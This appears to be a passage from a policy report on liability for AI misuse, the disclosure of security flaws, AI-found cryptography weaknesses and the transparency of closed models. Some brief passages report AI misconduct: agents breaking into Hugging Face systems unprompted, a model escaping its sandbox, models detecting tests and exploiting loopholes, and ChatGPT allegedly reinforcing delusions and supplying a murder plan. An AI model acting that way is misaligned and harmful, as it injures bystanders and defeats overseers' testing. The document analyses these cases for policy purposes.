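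Florida's government has taken legal action over the same shooting. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state's June 2026 lawsuit accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters. The state's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation.

In the stalking case from April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked. His former girlfriend alleges that the company knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

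James Gates, a man from North Carolina, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in October, having survived an alleged poisoning by his estranged wife the year before. The suit makes nine legal claims, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Gates alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions about him and then gave her a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Bernard and Hendrix report that the organisation behind the suit expects it to join the coordinated cases in California, most of which concern harm to users. The suit was therefore still at an early stage in December.

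### Does the attacker's crime let the company off?

A victim can sue the attacker. The AI provider's records may help identify them, and a court can order the provider to hand over account details. But an attacker in prison may have little money, and a foreign hacker will probably ignore the judgment. Most victims therefore also need a claim against the provider.

To win a negligence claim, injured bystanders have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. By that standard, the company that declined the $4,000 safeguard was careless, because the safeguard would have prevented $5,000 of harm.

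When plaintiffs complain that OpenAI failed to warn anyone, their main obstacle is that there is no general duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence. This is a smaller obstacle when they allege that ChatGPT itself made the danger worse, because a company has a more general duty not to create unreasonable risks. Gates' allegation about the murder plan is of the second kind.

OpenAI can reply that the attacker's choice to commit a crime breaks the chain of causation between the company and the injury. American courts often accept this defence when the crime was hard to foresee, but they are much less likely to do so when the risk of that crime is the reason the defendant should have been careful. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot escape liability for a theft just because the stranger committed it.

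The 1975 California case *Weirum v. RKO General* shows how this can help a bystander. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another motorist, Ronald Weirum, off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, holding that the listeners' reckless driving did not excuse it because that driving was a foreseeable result of the contest.

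AI companies' own safety work may also make misuse look foreseeable. OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with violence because it expects some users to ask for it. But courts may require more than knowledge of this general risk, such as knowledge that the particular user was violent.

Another problem for plaintiffs is showing that the model made a difference. In the Florida State case, ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to liability. If the gunman could easily have learned elsewhere when the student union was busy, the shooting might have happened without ChatGPT.

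That argument works less well against Gates, because his wife could not have looked up a plan tailored to one marriage. In the Adams case, the alleged contribution was months of reinforcement, not information. The heirs will have to persuade a court that Soelberg would not have killed his mother without it, which may be hard because he was already ill. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota, likewise predicts that the negligence claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

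### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability, which some users' families are also claiming, would let bystanders recover damages for a defect without proving carelessness. California has applied this rule to bystanders since 1969, when its Supreme Court decided *Elmore v. American Motors*, a case about a car that hit another vehicle because of a faulty drive shaft. The court reasoned that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers because they can't inspect the product or choose a reputable maker. People harmed through a chatbot they never used can't do so either.

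The rule applies only if a chatbot is a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A federal court in Florida took a different approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a boy who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. National Law Review reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product because the claims focused on specific design features. Mondaq describes the question as still open after that ruling. The court decided only that the case could proceed, and the parties settled before it ruled on the merits, so other courts have little to follow.

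The choice between negligence and strict liability affects who pays for harm that happens even when a company is careful. In the earlier example, $5,000 of harm a year would continue even with the safeguard. Under negligence, a company that bought the safeguard would owe nothing for that harm, and bystanders would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company would pay if a defect caused the harm.

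In practice the difference is smaller, because a model that sometimes makes mistakes is not automatically defective. California courts often ask whether a design's benefits outweigh its risks, which resembles the test for negligence. But once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify it. That helps a bystander who has no access to the company's research.

### Free speech and Section 230

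OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment free-speech defence in the Florida State case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has asked the court to reject it. Some precedent supports her. The court in *Weirum* held that the radio station could not escape liability just because it had caused the death with words. In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual that a contract killer had followed. However, that publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI makes no such concession about ChatGPT.

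Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. The protection does not cover material that the company helped to create.

The plaintiffs in the Florida State case argue that OpenAI looks more like an author than a host because its chatbot composes its answers, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. They contrast ChatGPT, which they say reasons and communicates with its users, with "a passive repository for information". An AI company would have a better case if its chatbot had merely quoted someone else's web page. National Law Review expects AI companies to claim the legal protection for hosts, but American courts have not settled whether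 it covers them.

Even companies that host other people's posts have had trouble using Section 230 against complaints about design. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge refused to let Section 230 block claims that social media platforms had harmed young users' mental health. Chatbot companies seem to have a weaker defence, since their own models generate the answers.

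### Whom can a bystander sue?

The possible defendants depend on who was running the model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Open-weight model on the attacker's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes, and the provider may be able to identify them | Yes, and the host may be able to identify them | Yes, if the victim or the police can identify them another way |
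| Company running the model | Yes, usually the developer | Yes, the host, which may be a small firm | There isn't one |
| Developer of the weights | Yes | Possibly, though it can blame the host's missing filters | Possibly, though it can blame changes the attacker made |
| Likely evidence | Chats, account details and the company's internal discussions | Chats and account details, if the host kept them | Whatever remains on the attacker's computer |

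A developer that releases its model's weights can argue that the attacker removed the safeguards, so the model that caused the harm was not the one it released. Manufacturers often escape liability when someone has substantially altered their product. A plaintiff could reply that the alteration was foreseeable, as it was with GLM-5.3.

A plaintiff who wins such an argument may still collect nothing. An American, for example, would find it hard to collect a judgment from a developer whose assets are in China. People hurt by the misuse of a privately run copy of a model are therefore the least likely to be compensated.

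### Would liability drive out open models?

Open-weight developers object that liability for what other people do with their models would burden them most. After release they can't monitor users or ban attackers, but they could face claims for years. A developer might decide not to publish, and the defenders, researchers and small businesses that rely on open weights would lose out. Opponents of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, emphasized this risk.

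The objection is strongest against a rule that makes developers pay for every harm, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, an open-weight developer would have to take reasonable precautions before release, such as filtering its training data and testing what the model can do after someone removes its refusals. It would not have to monitor copies it cannot see. A court could still find that publishing a very dangerous model was itself negligent.

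In practice, closed providers may pay more in liability because their records make it easier to prove what happened. Suppose attackers do $10,000 of harm a year with a closed model and the same amount with an open one. If victims can prove their case for 30 percent of the harm from the closed model but only 3 percent from the open one, the closed provider pays $3,000 and the open developer pays $300, even though the closed provider's records may also help catch attackers. Lawmakers could reduce this imbalance by requiring providers to keep certain records, or by treating good monitoring as evidence of reasonable care.

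### New rules in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property and the loss of personal files, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Bystanders have the same rights as customers, and a company cannot use its terms to limit those rights. The manufacturer owes the same compensation even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

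The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the company refuses. When a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. These rules matter most for closed models, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

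The directive will still not cover many victims of AI misuse. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face after a break-in. A woman whose harasser made a sexual image of her would need to show medically recognised psychological harm, because an invasion of privacy alone is not enough.

The directive also leaves some dispute over what counts as a product. Its introductory text says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a dangerous answer is also just information. Claimants would probably reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer.

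Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a small model for anyone to use would probably qualify. If a company then builds that model into a paid product, the company is liable, not the university. Moonshot and Z.AI are harder cases because they publish weights for free but sell access to the same models. Courts may see the free release as part of the business. Models released under a restrictive licence, such as Meta's Llama, may not count as free and open-source software.

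A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for carelessness by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Businesses could have used it to sue, as could individuals. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. A business hurt by AI misuse therefore has to rely on each country's ordinary law, and may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model it has never used.

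### American proposals

American lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. That would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model.

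Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about the models. A patient harmed by bad AI advice would then have to rely mainly on a claim against the doctor. This makes sense if the doctor could have spotted the mistake, but less sense if only the developer could have prevented it.

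SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, would go further for the largest disasters. A developer that had published safety reports would be liable for harms such as the deaths of 100 or more people only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly, not if it had been careless.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law could matter if AI agents break into a bystander's computers without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The victim would still have to prove the rest of the case.

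### Insurance and very large harms

Compensation also depends on whether the defendant can pay. Many businesses rely on general liability insurance to cover claims by injured outsiders. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. If a small hosting company's policy includes such an exclusion, a large award could bankrupt the company and leave the victim with little.

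Insurers have reason to be cautious. They can usually cover accidents because few customers have one at the same time, but a fault in a widely used model could lead to claims against thousands of businesses at once. They also have little past data for setting prices. Their withdrawal removes a possible safety check on careless companies, which insurers could otherwise charge more or refuse to cover.

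The largest developers could pay for many individual deaths and injuries themselves, but some possible harms exceed any company's resources. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million a year. A $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $50 million to society but at most $5 million to the company, so it would not be worth buying for the company even if courts caught every careless developer.

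The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts correct this by adding punitive damages when a company's carelessness caused a minor injury but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would then pay something for the larger risk before a disaster happened. However, judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of an event that had never occurred, and some catastrophes might come without a smaller accident first.

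Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability there, so the public could still bear much of the cost of a very large accident. A similar fund for AI would give bystanders a more reliable source of compensation, but its members would have to include the developers whose models cause the harm. An American fund could not easily collect from a Chinese company that had published its model's weights and did no business in the United States.

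## When does keeping a danger secret protect people?

Keeping a danger secret protects people if somebody fixes it before attackers find it. If attackers find it first, secrecy leaves their victims with no reason to take precautions. AI companies have to decide whether to keep jailbreaks secret and, since 2026, whether to do the same with weaknesses their models have found in the cryptography that protects the internet.

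### Kerckhoffs's principle

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if it relies on a secret design, it has to replace the whole system after a single betrayal.

Anyone can read how the standard ciphers in modern encryption work, because the protection comes from the number of possible keys. Someone who tested a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. Publishing a cipher's design also lets researchers look for faster ways to break it, so people have good reason to trust a cipher that has survived decades of attempts.

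Security engineers often shorten the principle to "no security through obscurity", which goes further than Kerckhoffs did. He was writing about how to design a system, and his principle does not settle whether someone who finds a flaw in a system already in use should publish it right away.

A customer's access key for a closed model is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the provider can cancel it and issue another. A model's weights are harder to protect this way, because the provider can't disable a stolen copy. A filter's rules are part of the design. If someone who knew the rules could word a request for help with a weapon so that it fell just outside them, the filter would depend partly on obscurity.

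### When hiding a defence works

Soldiers have a slogan of their own, "loose lips sink ships". In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a mailing list for security researchers, Swire (2004) compared the two slogans and asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004), the paper he was announcing, explains that the effect of disclosure depends mainly on how often attackers can try and what they learn each time.

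A hidden minefield may stop the first patrol that walks into it, but the survivors then tell everyone where it is, and the army can't easily move the mines. A hacker can attack a computer system thousands of times at little risk, so its weaknesses seldom stay hidden for long. The table applies the model's five factors to a chatbot's filters. The model has only high and low ratings for each factor, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes, so it can't produce a score.

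| Factor | Secrecy helps more when | A chatbot's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Strength against a first attack | The hidden defence usually stops it | They stop most blunt requests and fewer disguised ones |
| Number of attacks | Attackers get few tries | Attackers get a great many |
| Learning | A failed attack reveals little | Each refusal shows which wording failed |
| Sharing | Attackers work alone | People post and sell jailbreaks |
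| Speed of change | Defenders can alter the defence before the next attack | The provider can change it for every user at once |

Three of the five factors count against relying on secret filters. The fifth counts in favour and can matter a lot. Suppose attackers send 1,000 disguised requests a day, and one in 10,000 gets past a filter whose rules they don't know. They need ten days on average to find a request that works. If the provider then takes a day to notice and repair the weakness, and the attackers have to start again, they have a working request about 9 percent of the time.

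If the provider publishes the rules and one request in 100 gets through, attackers find a weakness in about two and a half hours, and the filter is open about 91 percent of the time. If repairs took 30 days, the filter would be open 75 percent of the time with secret rules and nearly always with published ones. Secrecy therefore helps most when the provider repairs quickly. The example leaves out the mistakes that outsiders might spot if they could read the rules. A provider can get some of that help privately, as Anthropic did when outside experts helped rewrite the rules of its biology classifier.

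Secrecy is more useful for account monitoring than for filters. An attacker learns about a filter from every refusal, but may learn nothing about monitoring until the company closes the account. Swire similarly argued that secrecy greatly helps those conducting surveillance.

Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's view that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. Aitel wrote that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know when someone hacks them. This is a serious problem for any defence that relies on secrecy, because a company that misses an attack will not change its filter before the next one and may keep guarding a secret that attackers already know.

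Companies also keep secrets to stay ahead of competitors, which is the subject of Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. An AI company that withholds test results for security may also prefer that its customers not see them.

### Dangers with no quick repair

Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because they can usually repair it. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers not to assume that their field works the same way.

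After OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, other teams published similar models. They defended publication with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could easily build their own models and that defenders needed to study the threat.

Shevlane and Dafoe's best counterexample is a fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. The criminals exploited a human weakness, which is that people recognise each other by voice. No programmer can patch that, and people who stopped trusting familiar voices would lose something valuable. Some physical systems have the same problem. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

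One reply is that publishing a model helps defenders build detectors for its output. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, tested this. When they discarded the articles that their detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest, unless they trained it on many of the new articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering before posting anything. Even a good detector may be impractical. For example, a system for catching fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls.

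A second reply is that attackers will get the knowledge anyway. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show how easy it was. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a government might do the same, but most wrongdoers have less talent and money. They think publication most helps people who can use a discovery but could not have made it. Publishing code or weights along with a paper extends that help to less skilled people.

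They also reject the excuse that another team would soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That test is sensible for a field that can agree on rules, but less useful to a company whose foreign competitors publish the weights of capable models every few months, because its own restraint then delays the danger only until the next release.

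Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases". They did not weigh the other benefits of science, and they conceded that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account.

Their argument still fits voice fraud, fake sexual images and biological weapons, where defences are slow or costly. It fits less well where models find flaws in software, because ordinary patches can fix them, or where a provider can repair a jailbreak on its own servers.

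### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Suppose a company finds a flaw in widely used software. If it tells nobody, its own staff need 12 months to get the flaw repaired. If it publishes everything, other people help and users act faster, so the repair takes three months, but attackers know about the flaw throughout.

The danger of secrecy depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, the chance that they know about it is 5 percent in the first month, 9.75 percent in the second and 46 percent in the twelfth. For a monthly chance p, the chance in month t is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If the flaw goes unrepaired for a year, the expected time during which attackers know about it is the sum of the twelve monthly chances, or 3.3 months.

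| Attackers' monthly chance of finding the flaw | Secret, 12-month repair | Published, 3-month repair | Only the software's makers know, 4-month repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.5 months | 3 months | 0.2 months |
| 5 percent | 3.3 months | 3 months | 0.5 months |
| 10 percent | 5.5 months | 3 months | 0.9 months |

Complete secrecy protects people better than publication at 2 percent and worse at 10 percent, and the two are equal at about 4.5 percent. Telling only the software's makers protects people better than either, which is why security researchers usually do that first and why Anthropic set up Project Glasswing. This approach works only if a small group can fix the software and keep the danger secret.

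The calculation assumes that attackers have the same chance of finding the flaw every month, that they start using it at the beginning of the month they find it, and that everyone installs the repair on the same day. It also assumes that every exposed month is equally bad, which is probably the weakest assumption. An attacker who finds a flaw alone may use it sparingly to keep it secret, whereas publication makes it available to every criminal at once. If publication made each exposed month five times as harmful, the three exposed months after publication would count as 15, and secrecy would be better even if attackers had a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw each month.

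The table also favours secrecy by assuming that attackers don't know about the flaw at the start. As Aitel's objection implies, the company can't be sure of that. If there were a one-in-four chance that attackers already had the flaw, the first figure in the table would rise from 1.5 months to about 4.1, and publication would be better even against attackers who find little by themselves.

For the kind of danger Shevlane and Dafoe describe, publishing might cut the repair time only from 12 months to 10. Secrecy would then be better at all three rates.

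### The lattice results that Anthropic published

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide what to do with attacks on cryptography that its models had found. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that these were unreleased Claude models. Some of the results concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Certain lattice problems are so hard that cryptographers have used them to build post-quantum encryption, which should resist the quantum computers that may one day break today's methods.

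Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, on 16 November and published them two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a new quantum attack on some lattices with a regular internal structure. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main American post-quantum standards, rely on lattices of this kind.

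The attack does not threaten either standard in practice. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking their smallest versions. Older attacks are also impractical but would need vastly less computation. The result matters because it shows that making each component of the lattice larger would increase security against a quantum computer much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The standards keep the components the same size and add more of them, so they are protected more by the sheer number of operations required than by the result being theoretical.

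Publishing was an easy decision by the standard of the worked example, because attackers can't use the method and defenders learned where future attacks may come from. CIRG thinks someone may well improve the attack soon, so it advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine methods based on different mathematics. It still recommended moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods far more easily. NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

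Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and that some of its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the regular structure. CIRG asked AI companies to publish more results like these, including what they tried, which systems held and how much effort they spent. Such a record might save attackers from trying a few methods that don't work, but it gives them no new attack, and defenders can use it to see which systems have survived a serious attempt.

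### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

The companies treated a second group of findings very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They added that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

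| | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What an attack would need | A large quantum computer and an impossible amount of work | Not public |
| Systems at risk | None in practice so far | Some cryptography now in use |
| Remedy | Larger safety margins and a wider choice of methods | A move to post-quantum cryptography |
| What the public received | The full results | A warning and advice to move |
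| Who could check the claims | Anyone with the expertise | The government and the people it or the companies briefed |

None of the choices in the worked example fits these findings well. A small group can't make the repair quietly, because millions of organisations have to change their own systems. Full publication would help attackers long before most of those organisations had finished. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own changes forward by years and still expected to need until the first half of 2027.

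The US government chose partial disclosure. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move. In a joint statement with two other government offices, it said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and it did not name any weakness. In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) had raised the possibility of partial disclosure in reply to Swire, pointing out that people who favour disclosure do not want to reveal every detail.

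A warning of this kind can work quite well in theory. Suppose it cuts the 12-month repair to six months but doubles attackers' monthly chance of finding the problem from 5 to 10 percent, because they now know there is something to find. The expected exposure is about 1.8 months, less than under either secrecy or publication. It would reach three months only if the warning raised attackers' monthly chance to nearly 20 percent.

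### How much did the warning give away?

The NSA's warning revealed more than it stated. It told organisations to look for certain cryptographic methods in their systems. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), published the same day, compared that list with the agency's older advice. The list included 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web traffic, but left out larger curves and RSA, another common method. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack worked on ordinary computers.

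Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this. If it is right, attackers can make the same inference and know what to use their own models to look for. They still have to find the method, which may be very hard, but knowing that a solution exists helps a research team decide what to work on.

Defenders got conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the government's warning was serious and that he had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Valsorda thought RSA might work as a stopgap, and the NSA's guidance allowed it. An administrator who could replace only some systems that month needed to know which advice was right.

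In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) blames this confusion on the lack of solid information. He fears that organisations will rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline. NIST's statement did not help much, because the confidence it expressed seems to cover only the published lattice results. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring old methods but did not name any weak ones. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA.

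The warning led Google and Mozilla to speed up their plans, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story. But it came late for everyone outside the discussions. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks between the companies and the government to the summer, so at least two months passed before the public heard anything. Because the companies won't say when they made the discoveries, outsiders can't judge whether they needed that long.

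Changing encryption will not protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Publishing the method after everyone has switched could therefore still expose old medical records or the names of informants. That is a reason to keep the method secret for longer than an ordinary software flaw, which loses most of its usefulness to attackers once everybody has installed the patch.

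### Withholding a discovery and stopping the search

The NSA reportedly wanted AI companies to pause some research as well as keep quiet. Geo News cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. The joint statement mentions no pause, and *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed the accounts of its request.

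According to VandeHei, officials feared that China could steal the work. This gave them a reason to worry about the research itself, since an attack can be stolen once it is developed, even if it is never published. The companies reportedly had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, accepts secrecy about discoveries but opposes slowing them down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure in coordination with the government, especially when defenders need time to respond. But people trust a cipher because others have tried to break it, and mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest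 in public confidence in cryptography. The joint statement cites the essay with approval, though both companies also have an interest in continuing their research.

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the unnamed sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese laboratory could reproduce the findings 90 days after the warning, a company that took seven months to change its encryption would be exposed for four months.

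In the worked example, if a pause delays the discovery of a flaw by two months, the 12-month repair also starts two months later. With a 5 percent monthly chance that attackers learn of the flaw, the expected exposure rises from 3.3 to 4.3 months. To make up for that, the pause would have to cut the monthly chance to about 3.6 percent. This is possible if theft from American companies is one of the main ways attackers would learn of the flaw, but unlikely if they would mostly find it with their own models. A pause also would not protect the findings already on the companies' servers, whereas better security would protect them without stopping the search.

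Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when, because encryption is a special case. The government has information that the companies lack, including some idea of what foreign agencies already know. But the NSA also gains from weaknesses in other countries' encryption, so if it learns of a new flaw first, it might prefer to use it for a while before anyone repairs it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

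## What can outsiders find out about a closed model?

Once a developer releases a closed model, outsiders can learn a good deal about what it can do. They can learn less about how well its safeguards work, and very little about unreleased models or incidents that nearly caused harm. A hospital security team deciding how soon to replace old equipment would want to know all of this.

| What the team needs to know | What closed developers publish | What they usually keep back | What open weights would add |
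|---|---|---|---|
| What released models can do | Test results at launch | Many of the test questions and settings | Anyone could run more tests, even with safeguards removed |
| What internal-only models can do | Occasional announcements | Most results, and often the model's existence | Nothing, because the developer has not released these weights |
| How well safeguards work | Summaries of tests | The exact rules of filters, and many of the attacks that worked | The strength of trained refusals, but nothing about filters or monitoring |
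| What misuse has occurred | Counts of bans, and selected cases in threat reports | Most individual cases | Nothing |
| Which incidents nearly did harm | A few, sometimes only after a victim has spoken | Probably most of them | Nothing |

Publishing the weights would therefore answer only some of the team's questions. Weights do not show who is using a model or what data it was trained on. Knowing the training data would help outsiders judge whether the developer had filtered out dangerous material. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with a full account of its training data.

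### System cards

The main public document about a closed model is its system card, which the developer usually publishes on the day of release. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards give test results, describe attempts to misuse the model and explain which safeguards the company added. They can include unwelcome facts, such as Mythos Preview's escape from its sandbox and the hidden limits on Fable 5.

Developers choose the tests for their own models, and outsiders can seldom repeat them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined what 13 companies had disclosed about their leading models. Twelve published tests of their model's abilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to rerun them. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked, and none of them let outsiders reproduce those results.

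None of the 13 disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data. A model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is, which could lead defenders to prepare for a threat that does not yet exist.

Understating a model's risk is more dangerous than overstating it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A company could then publish an honest system card that understates the risk.

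### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' study is the latest edition of this index. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release.

Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A low score can therefore partly reflect how little effort a company put into the process. The models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, so the scores apply to Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, not the models of late 2026.

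The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several harder to satisfy. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM also reports that 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent the year before.

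The five developers with open weights averaged 50, and the eight with closed weights averaged about 35. Most of that gap comes from the indicators on training data and computing power, so it has little to do with misuse. Seventeen indicators relate more directly to misuse, covering risks, safeguards, and monitoring after release (including bug bounties and incident reports). The table shows how many of the 17 each company satisfied.

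| Company | Weights | All 100 indicators | The 17 on risks, safeguards and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 16 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 11 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 11 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 6 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 |
| Average of all five open developers | | 50 | 6.4 |
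| Average of all eight closed developers | | 35 | 6.5 |

The open developers' lead disappears on these 17 indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed far more than Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known than IBM's. Outsiders can make up for some of the missing information by testing the open models themselves, but they cannot do this with xAI's closed model.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. It is weaker evidence about what the leading developers could safely disclose, because IBM's model was small, cost about $10 million to build, and probably had few dangerous abilities to describe.

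### Who gets to test closed models

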